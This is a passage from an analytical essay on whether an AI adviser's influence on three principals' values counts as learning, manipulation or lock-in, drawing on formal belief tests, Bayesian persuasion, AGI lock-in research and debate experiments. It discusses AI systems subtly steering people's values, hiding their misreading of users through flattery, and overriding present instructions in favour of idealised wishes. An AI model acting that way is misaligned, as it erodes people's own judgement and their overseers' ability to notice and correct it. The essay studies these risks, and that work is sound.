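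A test for drift based on Hills's abilities would be a poor way to detect selective fluency, because it would favour whatever the adviser explains best. Suppose an examiner asked Ada to explain the case for the reserve, apply it to a new medical technology, and name a fact that would change her mind. She would pass easily after a year with a superintelligent teacher. Wei Dai's sincere adviser with a biased view of moral philosophy could produce the same competence, since it would teach its reasons thoroughly. Bruno might fail because he has never been able to explain why knowledge matters to him, although he cared about it long before he met the adviser.

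Deference may even be safer than understanding in one respect. If Ada merely accepts the adviser's verdict, she knows it came from the adviser and can drop it if she stops trusting the adviser. Once she has adopted the reasons as her own, she may not return to her old view even if she loses that trust.

### Could Ada have predicted the direction?

A more exact test comes from the theory of rational belief. Suppose Ada is unsure which values are right and expresses her moral views as degrees of belief. In January she gives a 30% probability to the claim that later generations should come first, and she expects to spend the year discussing it.

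Bas van Fraassen (1984), in *Belief and the Will*, proposed a principle that relates her present belief to her future one. If P₀ is her probability now and P₁ her probability later, then for any claim H,

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r.

Under the reflection principle, if Ada supposes that she will later believe H to degree r, she should believe H to degree r on that supposition. Her degree of belief in H today must therefore equal the average of the degrees of belief she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

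For example, she may think that the year's discussions will leave her at either 60% or 10%. The average is 30% only if she gives the higher figure a 40% chance and the lower one a 60% chance, since 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. She can expect to change her mind, but not in a known direction. If she is sure that she will reach 60% by December, she should either move to 60% now or admit that she doesn't trust the process that will take her there.

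If Ada reaches 60%, that alone doesn't show whether she has drifted or learned, because a rational learner would get there 40% of the time. The test needs many cases, such as her views on 50 moral questions. If those views had moved, on average, towards whatever the adviser explains most fluently, and she could have predicted this, something other than learning would be changing them. The test would detect a steady bias of the kind that accumulates from one consultation to the next, but it would miss an unbiased random walk, even though that teaches her nothing.

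*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a second test that can detect some random walks. The test measures the uncertainty of a belief p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. A rational learner's squared changes in belief must, on average, add up to the reduction in uncertainty. In the example, Ada starts with an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her expected uncertainty in December is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15, so it falls by 0.06. Her expected squared movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2², which is also 0.06.

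Now suppose her belief had gone from 30% to 60%, down to 20%, and up to 70%. The squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.50, more than twice the uncertainty she started with. This can happen to a rational person by chance, but if it happened on most questions, she would be reacting to things that aren't evidence.

The reflection principle has known exceptions. People expect to forget what they had for lunch, and they don't trust the opinions they will have when drunk. A commenter on Byrnes's essay uses these exceptions to define legitimacy. On this definition, a process is legitimate for someone if she treats its results as the principle requires. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate. The commenter says that this is only a definition, and that what makes a process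 legitimate is still a big question.

The principle also applies only to what the learner herself expects. A chemistry teacher can predict in September what her pupils will believe in June without manipulating them. Similarly, the adviser may foresee Ada's move to 60% simply because it knows more than she does. In January, Ada could ask for its forecast. If she hears "60%" and trusts the coming year of advice, she should move to 60% immediately. If she doesn't want to, she has found out, before the advice changes her, that she doesn't trust the process. Her trust could still be misplaced.

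None of this applies if Ada has changed what she cares about without changing her beliefs about what is right. A woman expecting her first child may know she will soon care about the child more than almost anything else. She doesn't have to care that much yet, and she has no reason to distrust the change.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Whoever chooses a principal's evidence can steer her conclusions, even if she is perfectly rational. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He can choose what kind of investigation to carry out, but he must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

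With no investigation the judge never convicts, and with one that always reveals the truth she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | 60 convictions |
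| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | 40 acquittals |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before, so she satisfies the reflection principle. She also passes Augenblick and Rabin's test, and she makes no mistake in any individual case.

Ada could be in the judge's position. Suppose she starts at 30% and will vote for the reserve if she reaches 50%. The adviser's choice of which arguments to examine with her could put the chance that she votes for the reserve anywhere from 0% to 60%, even if the adviser is always honest and the reasoning is always flawless. An adviser with no wish to see the reserve built could reach 60% by accident if it is good at finding decisive objections to the reserve where they exist, but can otherwise offer only moderate support for it.

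Ada's new belief is the right response to her evidence. But even with honest evidence and good reasoning, her decision is open to influence, because it depends on a threshold and the adviser affects how often she crosses it. Further inquiry would help. If the judge could insist on an investigation that always reveals the truth, convictions would drop to 30%. A court may have a DNA test, but nobody knows of an inquiry that would settle how much later generations should count.

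### Learning that the adviser cannot influence

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a similar problem in an AI that learns what it should pursue while already pursuing it. Such an AI may steer what it learns towards goals that are easier to achieve. The researchers define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the AI can't change its average outcome by acting differently. It is uninfluenceable if the AI only discovers facts about its environment, and those facts determine the goal whatever the AI does.

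Suppose the adviser wants to find out whether Ada prefers A or C, and can ask its questions in two orders. If one order always leads her to A and the other always to C, the adviser can rig the result.

Now suppose that her answer also depends on whether she slept well. Good and bad nights are equally likely, and the adviser can't find out which she had. With the first order, she chooses A after a good night and C after a bad one. With the second order, she does the reverse. Each answer has a 50% chance under either order, so the process is unriggable. But on any given morning the order still determines her answer, so the process isn't uninfluenceable.

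Finally, suppose Ada wrote her ranking in a letter last year and sealed it. If the adviser's task is to find out the ranking in the letter, nothing it does can change the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

An uninfluenceable process would protect Ada well if a letter recorded her earlier ranking, but she may have no such ranking for the adviser to discover. Someone could specify another fact to use instead, such as what she would have valued without the adviser or what she would conclude after ideal reflection, but the test would then be only as good as that choice.

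### Comparing Ada with other possible Adas

The simplest comparison is with what Ada would value if the adviser had done nothing, as in Max Harms's stopgap about the closed shop and the pigs. Without the adviser, Ada would probably still put A first, so the comparison counts her move against the adviser, whatever her reasons were. Harms acknowledges this cost. As Byrnes quotes him, the measure would discourage an AI even from "talking about the history of philosophy". (Harms has also withdrawn the larger formula that contained the measure, because of a serious flaw in another part of it.)

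It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means. If the adviser had stayed silent for a year, the principals might have bought another AI system, or Ada might have fallen under the influence of a lobbyist. An adviser required to keep her close to that second baseline would have to imitate the lobbyist. Harms suggested comparing only over a short period, which avoids this problem. But if the baseline resets with each consultation, the adviser can move Ada by a hundredth of a unit 1,000 times, and no single comparison will show much.

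The comment on benevolent companies under Ammann's essay defends a related baseline, the one used in Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts objective. The commenter thinks that, despite its drawbacks, this baseline at least keeps an AI system's effect from being arbitrarily bad. That seems a good reason to use such a baseline as a safeguard, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether Ada has learned something.

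Ideal reflection is a more demanding comparison. Byrnes considers the proposal that an AI counsels someone when it moves her towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulates her when it moves her away from them. If Ada would put C first after such reflection, the adviser has only brought her there sooner. Byrnes doubts that the result of such reflection is well defined. He asks whether a person with infinite time would go mad, and what share of the population would arrive at true beliefs. An AI that followed people's ideal conclusions might also refuse to obey their present instructions.

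In *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they can lead to different values. Ada could reflect alone or in company, for a century or a million years, and with or without changes to her memory and intelligence. One ideal Ada might begin with the 50 million people and another with the trustee who spends a child's money. If they disagree, someone has to decide which of them has authority over the real Ada, and nothing outside her present values seems to settle it. Carlsmith thinks that at some point people have to choose what to value and can't rely on an ideal process to discover it for them, though he doesn't conclude that reflection is useless.

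A third comparison is with other advisers. Suppose ten people much like Ada each spend a year with a different adviser, and the advisers are all equally honest and knowledgeable. If nine of the ten end up putting C first, the peculiarities of Ada's own adviser probably had little to do with her move to C. If four choose C, three choose B and three stay with A, those peculiarities probably mattered a lot. Researchers could try a small version of this now by randomly assigning people to different AI models for some months and measuring how much of the change in their moral views depends on the model.

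This comparison seems the most useful of the three in practice, because it measures the adviser's arbitrary influence directly and doesn't require a perfect Ada. But advisers that share a bias will agree for the wrong reason, and a difference between them doesn't prove corruption. One good teacher may inspire a student to become a doctor when another would have inspired her to become a historian.

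An idea from the Alignment Research Center turns this kind of comparison into a rule for the AI. A commenter on Byrnes's essay explains, with low confidence, that the AI considers all the actions it could take and the future selves a person could become as a result. It takes an action only if those selves, taken together, approve of it. If an advertisement would turn someone into a lover of paperclips, that future self's approval wouldn't be enough to allow it, because nearly all of her other possible selves would hate the result.

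The commenter also works through a case in which experiences could change how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs. If equally many experiences push each way, her possible future views spread evenly around her present one, so on average she doesn't move. If one powerful experience would move her a full unit towards cats and none would move her towards dogs, her average shift depends on how likely that experience is when nobody is aiming at it. At even odds, she moves half a unit on average. But someone could equally argue that the experience is strange and deserves a lower chance, or that shielding her from it would take a strange effort and it deserves a higher one.

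The same holds for Ada. If one argument for the reserve would persuade anyone who heard it, applying the rule requires deciding whether hearing it is normal. Another commenter who wants to combine all the paths a person might take accepts that the person's values must also determine which paths count. The commenter looks for a self-consistent answer, but there may be more than one.

### Is there a precise definition to find?

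Byrnes suspects that these attempts keep failing because manipulation has no precise definition, or at least none that would help to build a safe AI. He uses John Wentworth's phrase "True Name" for a definition that holds up when a powerful system optimises for it. Byrnes thinks the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. This treats a person's will as uncaused, but everyone's desires have causes. The better an AI can predict people, the less use it has for the idea that some of their decisions start with them.

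The everyday idea of manipulation also includes a judgement of whether the influence was good, so people tend to say "counsel" when they like an interaction and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes mentions the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which gives a favourable description of techniques that could also be called manipulation. An AI could mislabel its own influence in the same way, and gradually shift people's norms while believing it was only giving helpful advice.

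Wentworth replies that a precise notion probably does exist, because capable minds seem to need one. A general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into parts. A process working on one part could often succeed more easily by taking over the processes that work on the others. If this happened all the time, the mind would never finish anything complicated. So any mind that works must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and different minds may arrive at the same one. Wentworth admits that his argument is frustrating, since it gives a reason to expect a solution without identifying it.

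Byrnes answers that human minds don't have such separate parts. If he needs to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes so he can look nice that evening, he may think of putting it in the dryer on high heat. He won't then solve the shrinkage problem by giving up on looking nice, because that goal stays at the back of his mind while he thinks about the dryer. A follow-up comment corrects the example. The process concerned with drying wouldn't delete the other goal, but it might accidentally draw attention away from it. People do often pursue a subgoal so intently that they forget what it was for.

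With the correction, Wentworth's argument gives Ada less reason for hope. The protection that working minds rely on apparently allows a good deal of unintended drift, since a mind only has to remember its purposes well enough to function from day to day. Someone who has ruined a sweater can also compare it with a plan for the evening that was clear from the start, but Ada had no settled plan for A, B and C when her year of advice began.

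Some commenters think Byrnes asks for too much. Deception, for example, can be defined without mentioning free will, as communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give someone false beliefs, which that person then acts on in a way that suits the deceiver. This definition works well for lies, but a well-intentioned adviser doesn't lie. Another commenter accepts that no sharp line exists and would let people decide where to draw one, since they could do so well enough to reach a future they like, if not the best one. This is probably right for ordinary cases, but Byrnes doubts that it holds in the long run, because advice can gradually change human judgement and culture, including people's idea of fair persuasion.

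## When drift becomes lock-in

Drift can lead to lock-in because values can change for a while and then stop changing. Suppose Ada, Bruno and Cleo spend a year gradually coming to favour the reserve (C), then write a permanent charter that puts C first. Their values drift for a year and may then stay the same for centuries. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a single slot.

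### What counts as lock-in

Whether drift can amount to lock-in depends partly on the definition. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, uses "lock-in" for a feature of the world, typically a harmful one, that stays stable for centuries or longer. Qiu and colleagues use it for ideas or values that become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. In Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change.

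Ord's definition leaves open who would have to be unable to make the change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) avoids this question by defining lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an extremely well-informed observer, such as one who had watched millions of civilisations like ours.

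Suppose this observer estimates in January what the energy will mainly serve in a thousand years, and gives A a 40% chance, B 25% and C 35%. By December the chances are 3%, 2% and 95%. By this definition, the group's priority has largely become locked in over the year, even if the group has used none of the energy and all three principals could still vote for A.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, because it covers rulers who could change course but never will. It has no sharp boundary, since it doesn't specify how far the uncertainty has to fall. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to make someone's current best guess permanent from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

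### How AI could preserve values

*AGI and Lock-in* makes three main claims about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human:

1. People could preserve very detailed specifications of their values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions run by AGI that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for an end.
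3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about whether lock-in is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues don't predict that anyone will attempt it. Past attempts have failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians worshipping any god but Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that past regimes were unstable because of foreign intervention, ageing and death, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion, and that AGI could weaken all of these.

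Writing preserves too little of what its author thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders, and later apply what it had learned to cases they never considered. If computers could emulate human brains, the institution could store the founders' own minds.

Digital copies also make it possible to correct errors. If each copy of a stored bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies in distant places makes it unlikely that an earthquake or other local disaster will destroy them all.

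Keeping the AI systems faithful to the stored values is harder, because they have to go on learning about the world, and this could change what they pursue. The institution could reload an unchanged copy of its original judge for each difficult case, which MacAskill compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Other AI systems could supervise the ones that had learned most, test them in simulated crises, and reset them often.

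A reloaded judge would need a briefing on everything that had happened since its creation, and its verdict could depend on how that briefing was worded and ordered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest reloading many copies, briefing them differently and letting them compare conclusions. If the verdicts still depended on the order of the arguments, the institution would have reason to suspect drift. It could then keep its AI systems away from the troublesome argument, or forbid philosophical inquiry altogether, so even an incoherent set of values could survive.

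Finnveden and colleagues are confident about preserving information and fairly confident that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure about keeping AI systems faithful, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could stay stable there if it were willing to give up growth and new technology.

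None of these methods checks whether the values were worth preserving. If the three principals store their December values, the copies will reproduce them perfectly, including anything the adviser's habits contributed. The hardest part of the method is also easier for these principals because their adviser is already honest and obedient, and an AI system that faithfully carries out their wishes could also guard a charter.

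### Three ways drift could end in lock-in

The principals could lock their values into institutions after those values have drifted. They wouldn't have to be power-hungry to want this. Once Ada sincerely believes that later generations come first, leaving the reserve open to some future majority looks irresponsible to her. MacAskill makes the more general point that people can usually protect whatever they care about better by staying in power, so giving up control may seem reckless to them.

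They wouldn't have to decide everything at once either. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. After ten rounds it would have lasted more than 10,000 years, although it never planned further ahead than the next round. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues add that a group unsure of its values could begin by making society stable in other ways and settle the values later, perhaps over hundreds of years. There might be no single moment when the values became locked in. The delay is sensible if the group uses it to think, but it also gives an adviser's habits hundreds of years to affect the result.

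New technologies might let the principals lock in their successors' values, and even their own. They could design AI successors that put C first, or live long enough not to need successors. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences far more precisely than they can now. Some preferences would be self-perpetuating. For example, if Cleo chose to care most about later generations and to want to keep caring about them, she would not want to undo the choice.

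A well-intentioned adviser would probably warn the principals before they did anything that would lock in their values. But they would weigh the warning by the values they held at the time. If they had come to see every delay as a danger to people not yet born, the warning might not stop them.

Drift could also become permanent because nobody can notice it any more. Tomašev and colleagues point out that human control requires both the ability to override an AI system and the ability to tell when an override is needed. The three principals could lose the ability to tell when an override is needed, even if they can still make one. They would still be able to reverse their decision at any meeting, but it would never occur to them to do so.

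Someone outside the group might still notice the drift, unless outsiders had been relying on the same AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that when many people consult the same or similar systems about important decisions, their choices become correlated in ways that don't reflect the diversity of their values. Developers can keep text from before AI, but this doesn't make people's present behaviour independent again. Likewise, Ada could reread a letter she wrote in January and see that she once put A first, but to get a reply to her December arguments she would need someone who still held the January view and could defend it.

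Tomašev and colleagues add a parameter for how well an assistant hides its misunderstanding of its user. If the assistant's estimate of her values is 0.5 away from her real values, hiding 80% of the squared distance would raise the chance that she uses the assistant from 29% to 78%. They have flattery in mind, which a well-intentioned adviser avoids. But principals might also miss the gap between the adviser's estimate and their real values because they had learned to describe their values in the adviser's terms.

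Finally, the principals' values could settle, with the adviser's habits keeping them in place. In the simple model of repeated consultations, drift stops when the influence of friends, books and experience balances the adviser's bias. To an outside observer, the principals would seem to have made up their minds.

Such a balance may be easy to disturb. Suppose other influences remove 0.5% of the accumulated drift between consultations, and the group switches to an adviser with no bias. Half of the drift would be gone after about 139 consultations, or seven weeks at 20 a week. If other influences removed 2%, it would take less than two weeks. So values that persist only because of an adviser's bias aren't locked in unless something preserves that bias. That could happen if the group never replaced the adviser, or if each new adviser learned its way of explaining things from the last.

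### Legitimacy and reversibility are separate questions

Whether a change of values was legitimate depends on how it came about. Whether it can be reversed depends on what happens afterwards. The three principals could find themselves in any of four situations:

| | Easy to reverse | Very hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | After hearing good critics on every side, they come to put C first. They review the decision each year and can still release the reserve. | After years of open debate, they come to think that nobody should ever use the energy for weapons that could end civilisation. They have AI systems enforce a permanent ban. |
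| **Illegitimate** | The adviser's uneven explanations lead them to put C first without their noticing. The reserve is untouched, and a few weeks with other advisers would change their minds. | The same unnoticed drift leads them to put C first. They write this into a charter that AI systems enforce, and design successors who will never question it. |

Lock-in and ordinary learning can therefore overlap, and they don't cover every case. The weapons ban could be both, while drift that a few weeks of conversation would undo is neither.

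The weapons ban might still be objectionable. A careful process can reach a wrong answer, which is why courts hear appeals even after fair trials. The ban also binds people who took no part in the debate, and they may learn something the principals couldn't have known. If legitimacy requires that people be able to correct the course of a change, as Ammann's account suggests, making a change permanent removes part of what made it legitimate.

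Keeping everything open also has dangers. If nothing is permanent, basic rights aren't either, and someone may eventually use the openness to lock in something much worse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to prevent this. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

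Permanence seems more objectionable the more it rules out. The weapons ban leaves A, B and C open, and later generations could keep it while disagreeing about almost everything else. A permanent ranking of A, B and C would settle the question the principals were least sure about, so even a year of excellent reasoning seems a poor basis for such a ranking.

Calling the illegitimate but reversible case lock-in would be misleading, since the principals could recover in a few weeks. But a group may be able to reverse a change and still be unlikely to do so. Suppose a simple majority can change the group's priority at any annual meeting, but the chance of this happening is only one in 10,000 each year. After 1,000 years, there is still a 90% chance that the priority has never been changed. Ord's definition would probably not count this as lock-in, because the members could still change the priority.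 Finnveden and colleagues' definition would, and it seems more useful here, since people who live with the result gain little from a right that nobody uses.

### The case for ordinary learning

Ada got her values from her parents, her school, the books she happened to read and the century she was born in, and she chose almost none of these. So the adviser had no uninfluenced values to corrupt. Lock-in must require more than influence that nobody chose, because otherwise every childhood would count as lock-in.

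Values would also keep changing without AI. An article in Forethought's newsletter on whether to hand control to AI systems that pursue the good argues that future values will probably be very different from present ones in any case. A difference from today's values is therefore not a disadvantage specific to AI.

In a discussion with Dai under Armstrong's post, Christiano asked whether value drift caused by AI was much more serious than drift caused by other technology. Dai replied that once superintelligent AI exists, all or most communication between people will probably pass through AI systems, which should affect people more than any earlier change in communications. Christiano agreed that the effect would be larger than that of historical changes, but did not agree that it would be unusually disruptive, because an aligned AI would be trying, if imperfectly, to minimise it.

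Christiano's example was how society has changed over the last few centuries. People do different jobs, children have to go to school, family ties are weaker and fewer people are religious. He found it plausible that these changes have done more than AI will to shift people's values in ways they do not approve of. He saw no principled reason to expect such changes to be good and those from AI to be bad.

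Christiano made one exception, for what he called an opportunity cost. People today can still let their values develop in whatever way they most endorse, but they lose that chance if they let their values drift without the fullest reflection. This is a considerable concession, because the loss matters much more if it is permanent. He also said only that the comparison seemed plausible to him. Nobody has measured how much of the change in values since 1700, say, people would disown if they understood its causes.

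The strongest practical argument for treating drift as learning is that fixing people's values in place could be worse. If the principals had protected themselves by fixing their values in January, they would have preserved loose first impressions about a choice nobody had ever faced. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform what a person cares about. An assistant that anchored people to their present values might prevent such experiences. They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from a person's past gives no weight to her future selves.

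In their model, any fixed pull towards a person's past values is a disadvantage while conditions keep changing. The principals' conditions have changed, because they have just gained a resource unlike any before it.

### The case for lock-in

The comparison with past social change also counts against Christiano, because that change was slow and came from many sources. Compulsory schooling spread over generations, so critics had time to object, and countries that tried different versions could see one another's results. MacAskill expects AGI to speed up technology so much that many of the important developments could happen within years or decades. If the same amount of change took a tenth of the time, people would have far less chance to notice and debate it before someone made the result permanent.

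Millions of parents, teachers and priests also differed from one another, so their peculiarities partly cancelled out. One adviser gives all three principals the same peculiarities. Qiu and colleagues observe that tailoring an AI to each user wouldn't remove the danger, because it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. (In their mathematical model, lock-in can occur with any number of people.)

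A small group with vast power also escapes most of the pressures that used to upset settled values. MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify themselves to opponents. A dictator never has to listen to opponents, and three principals who mostly agree might not hear from any either. In the past, new generations brought new views, but people who could live indefinitely or choose their successors' values might lose that source of correction.

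With enough power, even a single decision could be permanent. MacAskill's most extreme example is the settlement of space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the Sun's output over minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. That is presumably far more energy than the three principals have. But a preference for exploration (B), held for a few years while such a launch was possible, could have effects that no later change of mind would undo.

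It is harder to assess Dai's worry that small misreadings of how people want their values to develop could snowball. Errors snowball only if each one helps cause the next. For example, the adviser might misread Ada slightly, influence her in the direction of its mistake, and then take her new view as confirmation. Suppose the first error is 0.01 units. If each error causes another 90% as large, the total never exceeds 0.1 units, but if each causes another 110% as large, the total grows without limit. Dai gave no reason to expect the second case, arguing only that nothing obvious rules it out, even with a corrigible AI.

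Caution may not be enough, as Dai also suspected. A group that refused to commit itself while others settled permanent questions could lose its influence over them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI might also bring so much upheaval within a single lifetime that leaders would need much more stable institutions just to keep their power and stay safe. Once they had built those institutions, they could make them last far longer with little extra effort. The principals might then lock in their values as a by-product of protecting themselves.

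Drift under an adviser doesn't amount to lock-in by itself, and Christiano may be right that people have lived through larger drifts. But past societies had no reliable way to make their values permanent. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about the technology, the three principals would have one, so even a modest drift would be dangerous if it happened shortly before they used it.

### What observations would favour each side?

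Stability alone is weak evidence of lock-in. Most countries have rejected slavery for a long time, and few people would call this a failure to keep an open mind. Finnveden and colleagues think it is possible that all institutions willing to do enough philosophy would eventually behave in much the same way. If so, a group's values might stop changing because the group had found the right answer.

Comparing several groups would give better evidence of whether drift is learning or lock-in. Suppose ten groups like the three principals each consulted a different adviser for a few years, then exchanged advisers. If the groups' values moved closer together as they heard new arguments, that would be evidence of learning, provided the advisers didn't share a bias. If each group's values stayed close to where its first adviser had left them, that would be evidence of lock-in, because they would still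 depend on which adviser the group happened to have first, despite its later experience.

Researchers could also watch how a group responds to evidence against it. Qiu and colleagues note that lock-in requires people to hold their beliefs firmly and to have trouble taking in new evidence, and they want future simulations to test this by giving people an AI authority's opinion along with fresh evidence. For the three principals, it would be reassuring if strong objections to the reserve still changed some votes and the annual review sometimes reversed a decision. It would be worrying if they dismissed objections more quickly each year, or if each new commitment lasted longer than the one before.

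Christiano's comparison needs different evidence. Historians and psychologists could ask people which of their values they would disown after learning how they acquired them, then ask the same of people who had relied on AI advice for many years. His claim would look stronger if people disowned many more of the values they got from schooling and work than of those they got from AI. The answers would be hard to trust, though, because both kinds of influence also affect what people are willing to disown.

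## What could reduce drift, and at what cost

The three principals can take some precautions themselves by changing how they ask for advice and how they vote. Others would have to be built into the adviser. Nobody has tested whether any of these precautions reduces value drift over months or years, so the evidence comes from short experiments, elections and the habits of governments.

### Wording, options and order

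Showing people several frames side by side is the obvious protection against framing, and experiments on competing frames support it. The adviser could describe the reserve (C) once from the position of people today, once from a world in which A goes ahead, and once from the position of someone born five centuries from now. In Druckman and Nelson's study, conversation removed the effect of framing only when people had read different articles, so giving Ada, Bruno and Cleo one version each and having them discuss what they read may work even better.

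Presenting a briefing in several frames adds reading time, which grows quickly as the frames are combined. Three baselines, two units and two comparisons make 12 versions of a single briefing. The measure fails if the frame that matters isn't among them, and giving every frame equal space can make a poor one look respectable.

Randomising the order of options is a common remedy for order effects. California uses a randomly drawn alphabet to order candidates' names on its ballots, and Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) used this to measure the effect of being listed first. In primaries, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being first. In general elections, where voters can rely on party labels, order clearly affected only minor-party candidates and non-partisan races. Order seems to matter most when people have little other information, which is roughly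 the principals' situation.

Over many elections, a random order shares the advantage out fairly. The principals have only one energy supply to allocate, so for them it amounts to a lottery. If their preferences form a cycle and they vote sincerely, A, B and C each win a third of the time. They would learn more by voting in all three possible orders. If the same option wins every time, the order did no harm, and if each wins once, they have found the cycle and can look for a compromise. (This is practical only for short lists, as ten options can enter a knockout in about 1.8 million different orders.)

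With every shortlist, the adviser could also list the kinds of option it left out and the rule it used. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests that present systems need some prompting to do this. In one of its four scenarios, the chief executive of an AI company asks whether to pause development after warnings from the safety team. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly analysed that choice in detail and rarely questioned how the company was making it. Forethought's preferred answer adds options such as publishing the findings, contacting rival companies directly, or pausing for 90 days with criteria for resuming, and raises the question of whether the chief executive should be deciding alone.

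This is weak evidence because the note, dated 17 April, took a couple of days to produce and calls its conclusions "very tentative". Whoever lists omissions also chooses which ones to include, so people outside the group should be able to add to the list.

### Separate advocates for each value

The principals could counter selective fluency by giving each value its own advocate. The political scientist Alexander George proposed something similar for American presidents in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He argued that officials disagree anyway, and that a president should organise the disagreement rather than wait for them to settle it among themselves. Under multiple advocacy, the president listens like a magistrate to well-matched advocates and then decides. A "custodian" manages the process by strengthening weak advocates, finding someone to argue for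 an unpopular option, and opening new channels of information.

George set three conditions. No advocate should have a large advantage in competence, information, staff, influence or skill at persuasion; the president or someone close to him has to supervise; and there has to be time for real debate. Selective fluency breaks the condition about skill. If one system writes the cases for A, B and C, there are three advocates, but their skill may still be very unequal.

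Later evidence is mixed. Roger Porter's *Presidential Decision Making* (1980) gave a favourable account of the approach in Gerald Ford's Economic Policy Board, though Porter had been the board's executive secretary. Alexander Moens (1990) tested the theory on Jimmy Carter's foreign policy and was more critical. One problem was that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, both managed the debate and was one of its strongest advocates. In a study of 19 international crises, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) found that more careful decision-making tended to go with better outcomes, but David Welch (1989) disputed their reading of the Cuban missile crisis. None of these studies could randomly assign presidents to a method.

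In an experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), small groups of business students worked on a case. Groups that used a devil's advocate, or a debate between opposing plans, made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the result, so organised conflict could have a serious drawback for three people who must keep working together. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a devil's advocate playing a role stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. The same may be true of an AI system that argues for B on request, since it is also playing a role.

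Khan and colleagues (2024) tested AI advocates more directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and people who hadn't read the story judged between them. The judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% without any debate. This is encouraging, but the honest debater could quote the story, which contained the correct answer to each question. An AI advocate debating how much weight to give a life in the 26th century would have no such text to quote.

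The principals could at least limit how much each advocate says, since such limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in the persuasion experiments of 2026. Allowing 12 claims each, for example, would stop A from winning by sheer quantity. But it would also exclude claims that might be true and relevant, and there may be more to say for A.

Advisers trained alike would not give the principals independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sharing a developer or a design made this more likely, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Copies of one model with different instructions should make even more similar errors. They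 can disagree about which option is best when told to, and still share a blind spot about what makes an argument good.

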